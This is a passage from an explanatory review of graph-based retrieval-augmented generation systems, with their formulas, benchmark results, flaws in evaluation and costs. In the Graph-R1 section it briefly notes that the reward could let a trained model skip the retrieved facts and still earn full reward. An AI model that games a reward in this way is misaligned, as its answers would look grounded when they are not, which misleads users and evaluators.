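*p*(*v*) = (1 − *d*) × *s*(*v*) + *d* × Σ *p*(*u*) / deg(*u*)

The sum runs over every neighbor *u* of *v*. The seed weights *s*(*v*) are scaled to add up to 1. Dividing by deg(*u*), the number of edges at *u*, splits that node's score equally among its neighbors. The *damping factor* *d* is the chance of following an edge instead of jumping back to a seed. HippoRAG 2 sets it to 0.5, while web ranking typically uses 0.85. The lower value keeps more of the score close to the seeds.

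Software starts with *p* equal to *s* and applies the formula until the scores settle. A simplified graph for the Hort question has four nodes: the phrases "Erik Hort" and "Montebello", and a passage about each. The birthplace triple links the two phrases. The passage about Hort contains both phrases, so it has an edge to each. The passage about the village has an edge only to "Montebello".

Without New York, the rounded seed shares are 0.49 for each phrase and 0.02 for Hort's passage. This example starts the village's passage at zero so that any score it gets must come through the graph.

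| | "Erik Hort" | "Montebello" | Passage about Hort | Passage about Montebello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.000 |
| Round 1 | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.214 | 0.082 |
| Round 2 | 0.361 | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.062 |
| Round 3 | 0.354 | 0.405 | 0.171 | 0.070 |
| Settled | 0.355 | 0.410 | 0.167 | 0.068 |

In round 1, "Montebello" passes a third of its 0.49, or 0.163, to each of its three neighbors. The damping factor halves that, so the village's passage gets 0.082. Hort's passage receives half of 0.49 from "Erik Hort" and a third of 0.49 from "Montebello", for a total of 0.408. Halving this and adding half of the passage's own seed share gives 0.214. After three rounds, the scores are within 0.005 of their final values.

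The passage about Horton Park has no edge to any of these nodes. Its score can't exceed its own share of the seed weights, about 0.015, so the village's passage scores much higher despite starting with no seed weight.

In the real run, Hort's passage came first, Horton Park second and Montebello third. The full graph has far more edges. In the graph for the MuSiQue passages, there are about 13 synonym edges for every phrase node, and these make up four fifths of all edges. A phrase with many neighbors passes very little of its score to each, which may explain why Horton Park stayed ahead of Montebello. Horton Park's rank did no harm here, since the model reads five passages and needed only the first and third. Dense retrieval also ranked Horton Park second, but its third passage was about the English county of Hertfordshire.

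The formula does not account for what the relations mean, so an edge labeled "born in" spreads score the same way as one labeled "visited". The wording of a triple matters only when the software compares it with the question and when the filter evaluates it. The system then discards the triples and gives the answering model only passages.

### Microsoft GraphRAG: summaries of clusters

Some questions can't be answered by following a chain of facts. If a user asks for the main themes of a collection, every document may be slightly relevant, and probably no passage resembles the question. Fetching the five closest passages would give the model a tiny and fairly arbitrary sample. Edge, Trinh and colleagues designed Microsoft GraphRAG for such questions (*From Local to Global*, 2024).

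As in HippoRAG 2, a language model reads the documents in pieces and extracts entities and relations, but it also writes a description of each. In one of the paper's examples, a short news item covers NeoChip, a chipmaker whose shares have just started trading. The model describes NeoChip as a publicly traded company that specializes in low-power processors, and it describes the company's relationship with another firm: "Quantum Systems owned NeoChip from 2016 until NeoChip became publicly traded."

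The news item supports only part of that sentence. It states that Quantum Systems acquired NeoChip in 2016, but not how long it kept the company. The rest is a plausible inference by the model, which the graph stores as a fact. Edge and colleagues acknowledge that extracted relationships may not appear explicitly in the text, and treat extraction as a kind of summarizing.

The software then merges entities that have exactly the same name and combines their descriptions. If the same relationship appears several times, its edge gets a higher weight. The Leiden algorithm divides the graph into *communities*, groups of nodes with strong connections to each other, and then divides each community into smaller ones until it can divide them no further. In the resulting hierarchy, every node belongs to exactly one community at each level.

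Next, a language model writes a report on each community, starting with the smallest. The software adds descriptions of the community's entities and relations to the model's prompt, taking the best-connected ones first, until the prompt is full. If the descriptions for a larger community don't all fit, the software replaces some of them with the shorter reports on the communities inside it.

All of this happens before anyone asks a question. When one arrives, the system uses the reports from one level of the hierarchy:

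1. It shuffles the reports and divides them into batches that fit in a prompt.
2. A language model reads each batch, writes a partial answer and rates how helpful that answer is from 0 to 100.
3. The software throws away answers rated 0 and sorts the others by rating.
4. It puts as many of them as will fit into a final prompt, and the model combines them into one answer.

This suits questions about a whole collection because it doesn't depend on first picking out the relevant passages. Every part of the graph falls under some report, and the model reads all the reports at the chosen level, so a theme that appears faintly in hundreds of documents can show up in many partial answers. Some material is still left out. When a community has too much for one prompt, the system drops poorly connected entities first, and some partial answers may not fit in the last step.

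The final prompt contains partial answers rather than passages or triples. These answers are based on reports, which come from descriptions that a model wrote after reading the documents. That is probably fine for describing themes, but a date or a middle name has to be preserved through every round of rewriting, and the last model can't check it against the source. HippoRAG 2 avoids this problem because its extracted text never reaches the answering model.

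RAPTOR, another system from 2024, forms clusters without a graph by grouping passages by their embeddings, then summarizes each cluster. Microsoft GraphRAG also has a "local" mode, which starts from entities related to the question instead of reading every report. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used that mode when they compared GraphRAG with HippoRAG 2, so their comparison doesn't test the procedure above.

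### LinearRAG: entities without relations

Both of these systems need a language model to read every document before the first question, and it can misread them. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LinearRAG*, give the example of a sentence stating that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity, which an extraction program may turn into a triple stating that he did. They argue that a system that supplies passages doesn't need to extract relations, because shared entities are enough to connect the documents and the answering model can read how the entities relate in the original text.

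LinearRAG's graph has nodes for entities, sentences and passages, and no triples. A small conventional program finds the entity names in the text, and the software adds an edge between each entity and every sentence or passage that contains its name. This stage uses no large language model, and the work grows in proportion to the amount of text.

The difficulty is to find the bridge entity without any relations to follow. LinearRAG does this with the sentences. It first finds the entities in the question and *activates* the closest match to each in the graph, which means giving it a score. It also measures how similar every sentence is to the question. Then it repeats this update:

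**a**ₜ = max( **M**ᵀ( **σ** ⊙ **M a**ₜ₋₁ ), **a**ₜ₋₁ )

Here **a** lists each entity's score and **σ** lists each sentence's similarity to the question. **M** is a table with a 1 wherever a sentence mentions an entity and a 0 elsewhere. From the inside out, **M a** gives each sentence the total score of the entities it mentions, ⊙ multiplies that total by the sentence's similarity to the question, and **M**ᵀ passes the result to every entity in the sentence. "Max" stops an entity's score from falling.

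As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the film in the question about the founder of the company that distributed *La La Land* starts with a score of 1. A sentence stating that Summit Entertainment distributed the film links the two, as a "distributor" triple would. That sentence might have a similarity of 0.8 to the question, so Summit gets 0.8. A sentence about Black Label Media's stake in the film might have a similarity of 0.5, so Black Label gets 0.5. The software drops entities that score below a threshold, so a threshold of 0.6 would keep Summit and drop Black Label. Another round can reach entities one link further away, and four rounds or fewer are usually enough.

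The second stage runs PageRank on the entities and passages, leaving out the sentences. A passage's starting score is its similarity to the question plus a bonus for each activated entity. The bonus is larger if the passage mentions the entity often and smaller if the entity is further from the question. The five highest-scoring passages go into the prompt.

The printed formula for this stage appears to contain an error. It gives every node the same restart term, 1 − *d*, where personalized PageRank would use each node's seed weight. With equal restart terms, the effect of the initial scores would shrink with each round, and the final ranking would no longer depend on the question. Zhuang and colleagues call the method personalized PageRank, so their software presumably restarts from the activated entities and the passages' initial scores.

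### G³RAG: a graph made only of passages

Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Gain Graph*, remove the entities as well. In their system, G³RAG, every node is a passage, as in the simplest KGP graphs, and the edges depend only on embeddings. They argue that linking each passage to its nearest neighbors mostly connects texts that repeat each other, and that a useful neighbor should cover a related subject but add something new.

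They measure both properties with the angle θ between two embeddings. Its cosine is the usual measure of similarity, and they use its sine as a measure of novelty. The weight of an edge is the product:

*g* = cos θ × sin θ

A pair of passages with a similarity of 0.3 gets a weight of 0.29. The weight rises to 0.43 at a similarity of 0.5 and to 0.50, almost exactly the maximum, at 0.7. It would fall to 0.30 for near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.95.

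But G³RAG allows edges only between passages with similarities from 0.1 to 0.7, so it never uses the falling part of the curve, which starts at about 0.707. Within the permitted range, weight rises with similarity. The formula therefore ranks a passage's permitted neighbors in the same order as ordinary similarity would, although it narrows the gaps between the top ones. Most of the novelty seems to come from the cut-off at 0.7, which excludes near-duplicates.

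The software also penalizes passages that resemble almost everything in the collection. It multiplies the weight of each edge into a passage by exp(−βρ), where ρ is the passage's average similarity to the whole collection. With β at 0.7, the setting for MuSiQue, a passage with an average similarity of 0.5 keeps 70 percent of its incoming weight, and one with 0.3 keeps 81 percent. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, Li and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the penalty very small.

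When a question arrives, dense retrieval fetches ten passages and a language model keeps the best two as seeds. Each seed gets half of the total score, which is divided among its neighbors in proportion to the edge weights. Scores spread only once, unlike in PageRank, so the search reaches only the seeds' direct neighbors. As written, the formula also leaves a seed with no score unless the other seed links to it. Presumably the software adds the seeds back before it puts five passages in the prompt.

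In G³RAG, the question has no influence once the seeds are set, because the edge weights don't depend on it. A passage about Summit Entertainment receives the same share of the *La La Land* passage's score whether the user asks about the distributor or the soundtrack. G³RAG therefore relies mostly on the filter that picks the seeds to find passages relevant to the question. LinearRAG is more selective at this stage because it compares every sentence with the question.

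### Agents that search in several rounds

All the systems above search once and then answer. In others, an *agent* searches again for whatever is still missing, as in *CuriousLLM*, except that the agent is the answering model itself. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* distinguishes agents controlled by a prompt with fixed instructions, which needs no training, from those trained with *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many questions, and training makes the actions that earned a high reward more likely.

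*Graph-R1* (Luo, E and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained system that uses a *hypergraph*, in which one edge can join any number of entities. For instance, a single edge can link high blood pressure to both of the readings that define it, while a triple could link it to only one. A language model extracts these facts from the documents and stores each one as a short piece of text with a list of its entities.

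The paper illustrates the agent with a question about the spouse of the director of *In Memory of Sergo Ordzhonikidze*, a 1937 Soviet documentary. The agent first writes out its reasoning and sends a query for the film's director. It identifies Dziga Vertov from the returned facts, sends a new query for his spouse, finds Yelizaveta Svilova and answers.

For each query, the software ranks facts in two ways. It finds entities similar to those in the query and collects their facts, and it also compares the query with the text of every fact. A fact's final score is 1 divided by its rank in the first list plus 1 divided by its rank in the second, so a fact ranked first and fourth scores 1.25, while one ranked second in both scores 1. The software returns the five highest-scoring facts to the agent. After training, the agent takes about 2.3 to 2.5 turns per question.

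The reward for an attempt is:

*R* = −1 + *R*format + (F1 of the answer, if *R*format = 1)

The format reward is 0.5 for each correctly structured step, up to a maximum of 1. A model that answers immediately has taken only one step, so its total reward is −0.5 even if its answer is right. If it searches once and then answers, both steps count, and its total reward equals its answer's F1 score. This encourages the model to search at least once. During training, the model attempts each question several times, and training favors the attempts that score above the average for that question.

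But the reward doesn't depend on whether the answer came from the retrieved facts. A model could search, ignore the results, answer correctly from its parametric knowledge and still get the full reward. Luo and colleagues write that the reward discourages ungrounded answers, which is true only if ungrounded answers tend to be wrong. They also noticed that Qwen3, a newer base model, tended to rely too much on its own reasoning when trained this way.

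In Graph-R1's own description, the agent reads facts and their entities, so the graph itself serves as content. *PatternBloom* (2026), a later system that builds on the same kind of graph, describes Graph-R1's agent as also receiving the piece of text that each fact came from. Graph-R1 would then be a hybrid. Each piece can be up to 1,200 tokens long, so it could easily contain the answer in ordinary prose.

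The agent in *Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) queries a knowledge graph over several turns and reads entities and relations rather than passages. *AutoGraph-R1* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning to train the model that builds the graph. Training rewards that model when the graph helps a system find useful text, or when parts of the graph directly help the system answer questions.

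In each round of *RouteRAG* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2025), the model writes a query and chooses passage search, graph search or both. Passage search is plain dense retrieval. Graph search uses HippoRAG 2, which also returns passages, so the model never reads a triple. If the model chooses both, the software merges the two lists by rank, much as Graph-R1 does.

Because graph search is slower, the training takes search time into account. In the first stage, the model gets a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. In the second, a correct answer also gets a bonus of up to 0.5 if its searches took less time than average, or a penalty of up to 0.5 if they took more. Wrong answers still get 0, so even the slowest correct answer gets a higher reward than a quick wrong one, and the training doesn't favor guessing to save time. As in Graph-R1, the reward doesn't depend on whether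 the passages support the answer.

### LineageRAG: quotations for each part of the question

The systems that supply passages leave the answering model to work out which passage supports which step. *LineageRAG* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) records these links from the search to the final prompt. It takes its graph and PageRank settings from HippoRAG 2 and adds three steps that use a language model.

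First, the model splits the question into at most five *evidence demands*, each describing one fact that a passage must establish. In the paper's example, the question is about the launch year of an unnamed space shuttle. One demand is for the shuttle's identity, and the other is for its launch year. The software runs a separate PageRank search for each demand and records which search found each passage and at what rank.

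The model then chooses five passages that together cover the demands. The notes help it avoid picking several passages that support the same fact. In the example, a search with the whole question missed the passage about the shuttle *Columbia*, but the separate searches found it and led to the right answer, 1981.

Finally, the model copies out a quotation for each demand that the passages support. Software checks that the words appear in the chosen passage, ignoring capitals and spacing, and that the search for that demand had found the passage. It discards any quotation that fails either check. The answering model gets the five passages and the quotations that passed. The quotations seem to help, because removing them lowered F1 on MuSiQue by almost six points even though the passages stayed the same.

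LineageRAG writes all its demands before it searches, and it doesn't use the answer to one in the next. Its search for the launch year therefore can't mention *Columbia*, and it relies on the graph to connect the two. Graph-R1, by contrast, can search for Dziga Vertov by name once it has identified him.

The check on quotations guarantees only that the source contains the words; a language model decides whether they establish the fact. Requiring quotations still gives some protection against errors in the graph. The false triple about Black Label Media distributing *La La Land*, for instance, could send the search to the wrong passage, but it could not appear in the prompt as a fact. The prompt would instead contain the original sentence about the company's stake. If no passage named the distributor, that demand should end up without a quotation.

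## How much better are the answers than with plain retrieval?

Published estimates of the gain from a graph range from nothing to more than 40 percentage points. Much of that range comes from differences in which documents each method could search, how much text reached the model, and how the researchers marked the answers. When all the methods search the same documents with a strong embedding model, the better graph systems usually beat plain retrieval by about 4 to 10 F1 points on multi-hop questions. Part of that lead comes from steps that don't need a graph. Graphs add little or nothing on simple factual questions.

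### A 27-point gap

RAGSearch, the benchmark Dongzhe Fan and colleagues built for *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, tests the same answering models with dense retrieval and with five alternatives, Microsoft GraphRAG, RAPTOR, HippoRAG 2, LinearRAG and HyperGraphRAG, whose edges can join more than two entities. The questions come from three multi-hop sets (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue) and three general sets (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), whose questions mostly need only one passage. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer anywhere.

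Fan and colleagues first tested the model Qwen2.5-7B with a single search. With dense retrieval, it answered an average of 25.2 percent of the multi-hop questions correctly. With the best of five graph methods for each question set, it averaged 52.4 percent, a lead of 27.2 points. On the general sets, the lead was only 0.5 points. Picking the best method after seeing the scores favors the graph methods, but that alone is unlikely to produce a 27-point gap.

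### Two different collections

Dense retrieval and the other methods searched different documents. Dense retrieval searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which contains about 21 million passages in its standard form. The other methods searched only the passages that come with the questions, which for HotpotQA means ten paragraphs per question. Even if they pooled the paragraphs from all 7,405 test questions, they had at most 74,050 to search, and the Wikipedia copy has nearly 300 times as many.

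This makes dense retrieval look worse than it is. Each extra passage adds a chance that an irrelevant one will match the question better than the right one. Multi-hop questions suffer most because the second passage they need often matches the question only weakly. A question that needs only one passage usually resembles it closely, so that passage can still rank first among millions, which may be why the gap almost vanished on the general sets. The 2018 copy may also omit some facts or word them differently from the passages the question writers used.

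One result strongly suggests that something other than graphs caused the gap. In a run on MuSiQue where the model split each question into smaller ones, dense retrieval scored 13.3 percent and HippoRAG 2 scored 55.1 percent. But RAPTOR, which uses no graph and only clusters and summarizes passages, scored 55.3 percent. RAPTOR is unlikely to have gained 42 points from its design alone, and the smaller collection is the obvious explanation.

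The recall figures are harder to explain. When the model could search HotpotQA repeatedly, Fan and colleagues measured a recall of 79.4 percent with dense retrieval and 80.3 percent with HippoRAG 2, while the shares of correct answers were 33.7 and 42.4 percent. With agents trained with reinforcement learning, recall was 81.7 and 83.5 percent, and the shares of correct answers were 34.8 and 53.7 percent. If recall here means the share of all needed passages that was retrieved, both methods had nearly the same evidence, and the size of the collection can't explain the difference in correct answers. But Fan and colleagues also describe the measure as a document hit rate. If one relevant passage is enough for a hit, the measure would miss the typical multi-hop failure, finding the first passage but not the second.

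Running dense retrieval on the same passages as the graph systems would answer this question. Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison when they tested RouteRAG, apparently with the same passages for both methods. With Qwen2.5-7B, plain retrieval averaged 34.6 F1 on the three multi-hop sets and HippoRAG 2 averaged 34.9. With the 3-billion-parameter version, the averages were 28.9 and 33.0, so both gaps were far smaller than 27 points.

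### Results on a shared collection

Comparisons can also go wrong when the documents are the same. *Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering* (2026) points out that tests of whole systems often change the graph, the embedding model, the answering model, the prompt and the amount of context all at once, so it uses a matched dense retriever as a control. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) keeps the questions and answering models fixed and uses one graph in two ways, to find new passages and to restate passages the system has already found.

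Two of the 2026 papers that introduced new graph systems also include fairly well-matched tests. Zheng and colleagues, who developed LineageRAG, and Li and colleagues, who developed G³RAG, each used 1,000 questions from each multi-hop set. Within each test, the methods below searched the same passages using the same embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, and passed five of them to the answering model. These are the F1 scores:

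| Test and method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues: dense retrieval | 73.0 | 60.5 | 46.2 | 59.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues: HippoRAG 2 | 72.6 | 69.2 | 49.9 | 63.9 |
| Zheng and colleagues: LineageRAG | 75.3 | 77.9 | 55.8 | 69.6 |
| Li and colleagues: dense retrieval | 75.3 | 60.4 | 46.2 | 60.6 |
| Li and colleagues: HippoRAG 2 | 75.3 | 70.6 | 47.6 | 64.5 |
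| Li and colleagues: G³RAG | 78.0 | 69.2 | 52.3 | 66.5 |

The HippoRAG 2 row is the most useful because neither team designed that system. It beat dense retrieval by about 4 points on average in both tests, but most of that came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it led by 9 to 10 points. It gained nothing on HotpotQA, where dense retrieval already found 93 percent of the needed passages and left little room for improvement. The template-based questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA probably suit a graph of entities and relations better than real users' questions would.

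The lead over plain retrieval also depends on the embedding model. When Li and colleagues switched to Qwen3-8B-embed, dense retrieval averaged 59.5 and HippoRAG 2 averaged 59.9. G³RAG kept a clear lead with 64.9.

Other structured systems did worse than dense retrieval in the same test. With NV-Embed-v2, LinearRAG averaged 57.1, RAPTOR 50.2, and LightRAG, which looks up entities and relations matching keywords from the question, 29.0. These scores may be somewhat unfair to the older systems, since researchers rarely tune a competitor's system as carefully as their own. Still, they show that adding a graph can easily make answers worse.

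Both new systems also use a language model in ways that plain retrieval normally doesn't. When Li and colleagues added G³RAG's language-model filter to dense retrieval, the average score rose from 60.6 to 63.4, so the graph accounts for only about 3 points of G³RAG's 6-point lead. Without the filter, G³RAG scored 60.5, no better than plain retrieval. LineageRAG's quotations account for more than half of its lead over dense retrieval on MuSiQue, and a system with no graph could add quotations too.

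### Do agents or larger models close the gap?

If a model can search again after reading the first results, it may not need a graph to lead it to the second passage. Fan and colleagues tested this with several agents. Search-o1 lets the model decide when to search and condenses what it finds. GraphSearch splits the question into parts and checks whether there is enough evidence. Search-R1, like Graph-R1, was trained to search using reinforcement learning, but it uses dense retrieval. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on the three multi-hop sets.

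| How the model searches | Dense retrieval | Best of five alternatives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 25.2 | 52.4 | 27.2 |
| Search-o1 | 25.3 | 46.9 | 21.6 |
| GraphSearch | 33.0 | 64.6 | 31.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.9 | 53.5 | 25.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that agents partly narrow the gap, from 27.23 points to 26.59. But the second figure averages the gaps for Search-o1 and GraphSearch, which moved in opposite directions. Search-o1 narrowed the gap only because the graph side got worse, while dense retrieval stayed at about 25 percent. GraphSearch improved both sides but widened the gap. The two sides also searched different collections, so none of these gaps is a good estimate of what a graph adds.

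The scoring rule also favors methods that produce longer answers, because a longer answer is more likely to contain the reference. On F1, which penalizes extra words, the single-search gap was about half as large, at 13.6 points on HotpotQA and 12.1 on MuSiQue. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, dense retrieval was more than 11 points ahead. With GraphSearch and a graph, 58.6 percent of the HotpotQA answers contained the reference, but the F1 score was only 5.5, which suggests that the answers were very long.

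Li and colleagues provide a better test of repeated searching, because every method used the same passages. IterRetgen, a method that alternates between searching and writing, raised the average F1 of dense retrieval from 60.6 to 64.3, almost exactly what HippoRAG 2 achieved with one search. Using G³RAG for the searches inside IterRetgen raised the average to 68.4. G³RAG's lead over dense retrieval fell from 5.9 points with one search to 4.2 with IterRetgen and 3.7 with IterDRAG, another iterative method. Repeated searching therefore seems to provide some of the benefit of a graph, but not all of it.

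Training a model to search can matter much more than the choice of retriever. In Guo and colleagues' tests with a 3-billion-parameter model, plain retrieval averaged 32.0 F1 across five question sets, and HippoRAG 2 raised this to 34.5. Search-R1, which trains the model to search, reached 49.3 without a graph. RouteRAG, which can search passages or a graph, reached 55.7, but its training also differs from Search-R1's, so the graph may not account for the whole difference.

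Fan and colleagues also found that the average gap shrinks with larger models, but this is weak evidence that larger models make graphs less useful for multi-hop questions. Moving from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters cut the average gap from 14.7 to 9.7 points for agents with reinforcement learning, and moving from 7 billion to 32 billion cut it from 7.8 to 7.2 for Search-o1. These averages combine two multi-hop sets with two general ones. On the multi-hop sets alone, the Search-o1 gap was 14.4 points with the smaller model and 14.8 with the larger. It shrank on HotpotQA and grew on MuSiQue.

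### Which questions benefit?

Xiang and colleagues designed their benchmark, GraphRAG-Bench, to separate simple questions from harder ones. It uses medical guidelines, which have a clear structure, and novels from before the twentieth century, which don't. A typical fact question is which region of France contains Mont St. Michel. A harder one is how an agreement between two characters relates to people's view of England's rulers. The table compares accuracy scores for HippoRAG 2 and for plain retrieval with a *reranker*, a second model that re-sorts the search results.

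| Type of question | Novels: plain | Novels: HippoRAG 2 | Medical: plain | Medical: HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | 60.9 | 60.1 | 64.7 | 66.3 |
| Complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 58.6 | 62.0 |
| Summarizing | 51.3 | 64.1 | 65.8 | 63.1 |
| Creative writing | 38.3 | 48.3 | 60.6 | 68.1 |

The two methods were about equal at finding facts. For complex reasoning, HippoRAG 2 led by about 10 points on the novels but only 3 on the medical guidelines. One might expect the reverse, since the guidelines have the clearer structure. The benchmark may also favor graph systems, because Xiang and colleagues wrote the questions from networks of related facts that they had extracted from the text.

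Finding more evidence didn't always improve the answers. On the complex questions about novels, the original HippoRAG found 88 percent of the evidence, and plain retrieval with reranking found 64 percent. But HippoRAG's accuracy was lower, at 38.5 against 42.9. In *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on collections that mix text with structured data. Broader searches didn't improve answers proportionally, so the researchers warn that retrieval scores overstate the benefit of advanced systems.

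*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) also reports a split between simple and complex questions. It used the same passage length, embedding model and answering models for every method where possible. On Natural Questions, plain retrieval had an F1 of 64.8 and HippoRAG 2 had 61.0. On HotpotQA, HippoRAG 2 did better, with 63.0 to plain retrieval's 60.0. These differences of three or four points are much smaller than those in the RAGSearch results.

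They also tested both systems on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles. Microsoft GraphRAG's local mode answered 69.0 percent correctly and plain retrieval 67.0 percent, but the differences were larger on some types of question. On questions about the timing of events, the graph system scored 50.6 percent and plain retrieval 30.7 percent. On questions that the articles can't answer, plain retrieval was right 96.0 percent of the time and the graph system 80.1 percent. The graph system alone was right on 13.6 percent of all questions, and plain retrieval alone was right on 11.6 percent.

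When Han and colleagues put the results of both plain and graph retrieval into the prompt of a 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MultiHop-RAG rose by 6.4 percent over the best single method. Having a model choose one method for each question took less computation but raised accuracy by only 1.1 percent.

### How much of the gain is just more text?

Microsoft GraphRAG's local mode put an average of 9,770 tokens into the prompt on MultiHop-RAG, while plain retrieval put in 3,631. The graph system may have done better simply because the model had more to read. Han and colleagues checked this by giving plain retrieval enough extra passages to match the longer prompt. These are the percentages of correct answers with the 70-billion-parameter model:

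| Method | Inference | Comparison | Unanswerable | Timing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 94.9 | 56.3 | 91.4 | 25.7 | 65.8 |
| Plain retrieval, matched length | 96.0 | 59.6 | 88.7 | 43.7 | 71.0 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local mode | 92.0 | 60.2 | 88.7 | 49.1 | 71.2 |

The extra passages cut the graph system's overall lead from 5.4 points to 0.2. Han and colleagues argue that length alone doesn't explain the differences, and they are right about individual question types. The graph system still led by about 5 points on questions about timing, but it trailed by 4 points on inference questions, which largely offset that lead. A developer who wanted only a better overall score could have got almost all of the improvement by increasing the number of passages retrieved.

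A better graph might restore some of the advantage. When GPT-4o built the graph instead of the smaller GPT-4o-mini used in that test, the graph system's overall score rose to 75.1 percent, 4 points higher than plain retrieval with the longer prompt. But with an 8-billion-parameter answering model, the better graph made no difference; the score with it was 68.7, against 69.0.

### Weak baselines

*SelfGraphRAG* (Lagnese and Gaur, 2026) trains a graph retriever on questions that a language model writes from the graph itself. On MultiHop-RAG, the system had an F1 of 24.6, about nine times the 2.6 for plain retrieval. In Han and colleagues' test on the same dataset, plain retrieval led to correct answers for 67 percent of the questions. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a difference this large suggests that plain retrieval was barely working in the SelfGraphRAG test, which would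 make the new method look better by comparison.

The low score of 2.6 has at least two likely reasons. First, the answering model was Llama 2 7B, from 2023, and the embeddings came from RoBERTa-Large, a general language model from 2019 that was not trained for search. Second, the answers were probably too long. Correct answers on this dataset are "yes", "no" or a name. Plain retrieval had a word recall of 26.7 percent but a precision of only 1.9 percent, so even when an answer contained the right word, roughly 13 in 14 words were unnecessary. The score is therefore low partly because the answers were wordy, and not only because retrieval failed.

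Lagnese and Gaur used the same Llama 2 model in their own system, so that comparison is at least consistent. They acknowledge that they didn't test a newer answering model and that the gains might shrink with one. Their version of Microsoft GraphRAG scored 0.01 on the same questions, which also suggests that something in the setup worked badly.

The dense retrieval in RAGSearch also looks weak. Its F1 on HotpotQA was 20.1, lower than the 30.5 that ChatGPT scored in 2023 without any documents. ChatGPT was a different model, but beating such a low score is still only weak evidence that a graph helps.

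The answering model can also affect the score far more than the retriever does. Guo and colleagues list HippoRAG 2 with an average F1 of 34.0 when Qwen2.5-7B writes the answers and 61.2 when GPT-4o-mini does. Plain retrieval with Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.4, so its 27-point gap from HippoRAG 2 with GPT-4o-mini is mostly due to the answering model rather than the graph.

### When a language model judges the answers

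F1 and exact match don't work for open questions such as "What are the main themes of this collection?" Researchers therefore often ask a language model which of two answers is better. LightRAG's developers used this method and found that their system beat plain retrieval in 66.7 percent of comparisons on a collection of agriculture textbooks.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*, show that using a language model to compare answers can be unreliable. They ran LightRAG twice on the same questions and asked GPT-4o-mini to compare the two sets of answers. The result should have been close to a tie, but one set, whose answers were longer and came first in the prompt, won 90 percent of the time. Four other models also favored one set of LightRAG answers over the other.

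They trace the problem to three biases:

- *Position.* The judge prefers the answer it reads first. Swapping the order could change the win rate by more than 30 points.
- *Length.* The judge prefers longer answers. A difference of only 25 tokens, in answers averaging about 200, could produce a gap of more than 50 points between the win rates.
- *Chance.* The same comparison can have different winners on different runs. In five runs on the same questions, plain retrieval won twice, a graph system called Fast-GraphRAG won twice, and they tied once.

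To correct for these biases, Zeng and colleagues judged every pair in both orders, lengthened the shorter answer to match the longer one, allowed ties and repeated the whole test 25 times. LightRAG's win rate against plain retrieval on the agriculture collection fell to 39.1 percent, and plain retrieval won more often. Fast-GraphRAG and Microsoft GraphRAG still beat plain retrieval overall, but their win rates were higher by less than 10 percentage points.

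Zeng and colleagues also changed the questions, generating them from specific facts and the text around them. In the earlier tests, a language model wrote the questions after seeing only the beginnings and ends of documents. One question for the first Harry Potter novel asked which quantitative methods could predict box office success, which the book can't answer. Forty readers rated the new questions 4.4 out of 5 for being answerable from the book, compared with 2.9 for the old ones. The new procedure isn't perfect either, since taking questions from a graph may favor graph systems and making an answer longer can change its quality.

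Newer judges are less sensitive to the order in which they see the answers, but order still affects their choices. Han and colleagues compared summaries of meetings from plain retrieval and from Microsoft GraphRAG's local mode. GPT-4o judged the graph system's summary more comprehensive 97 percent of the time in one order and 12 percent in the other. GPT-5.4 did so 44 percent of the time in one order and 12 percent in the other. Averaged over both orders, the graph system won with GPT-4o as the judge, at 54 percent, but lost with GPT-5.4, at 28 percent.

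A related worry is that a model may favor its own writing when it judges answers. *Corpus-Guided Dual-Path Propagation for Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a graph system called NexusRAG, which scored 88.7 on HotpotQA when Qwen3.6-27B both wrote and judged the answers. Its developers also had three models judge one fixed set of answers from GPT-4o-mini. This is a sensible precaution, and it adds little work because the answers don't have to be generated again.

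### What does a graph cost?

Most graph systems need a language model to read every document in advance. Fan and colleagues measured this cost on Natural Questions, using GPT-4o-mini to build the graphs. The last column shows the average amount of text each system retrieved per question.

| System | Cost per million tokens of documents | Hours per million tokens | Tokens of context |
|---|---|---|---|
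| LinearRAG | $0 | 0.68 | 4,600 |
| HippoRAG 2 | $2.85 | 1.19 | 3,229 |
| HyperGraphRAG | $3.93 | 1.37 | 1,680 |
| RAPTOR | $6.38 | 1.70 | 814 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | $13.19 | 1.72 | 22,160 |

At these rates, a company with 100 million tokens of documents would pay $285 to build a graph with HippoRAG 2 and $1,319 with Microsoft GraphRAG. LinearRAG's cost is zero because it makes no calls to a paid language model, but that figure excludes the cost of the computer it runs on. Building the graph is mostly a one-time expense, so it matters less for a collection that gets many questions. The retrieved context adds a cost to every question, and Microsoft GraphRAG retrieves almost seven times as much as HippoRAG 2.

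Li and colleagues found even larger differences on the MuSiQue passages. LightRAG used 86.8 million tokens to build its graph and HippoRAG 2 used 14.5 million. G³RAG used none and was ready in less than half an hour. Answering a question took 0.3 seconds with dense retrieval, 1.0 with G³RAG, 1.2 with HippoRAG 2 and 4.5 with LightRAG.

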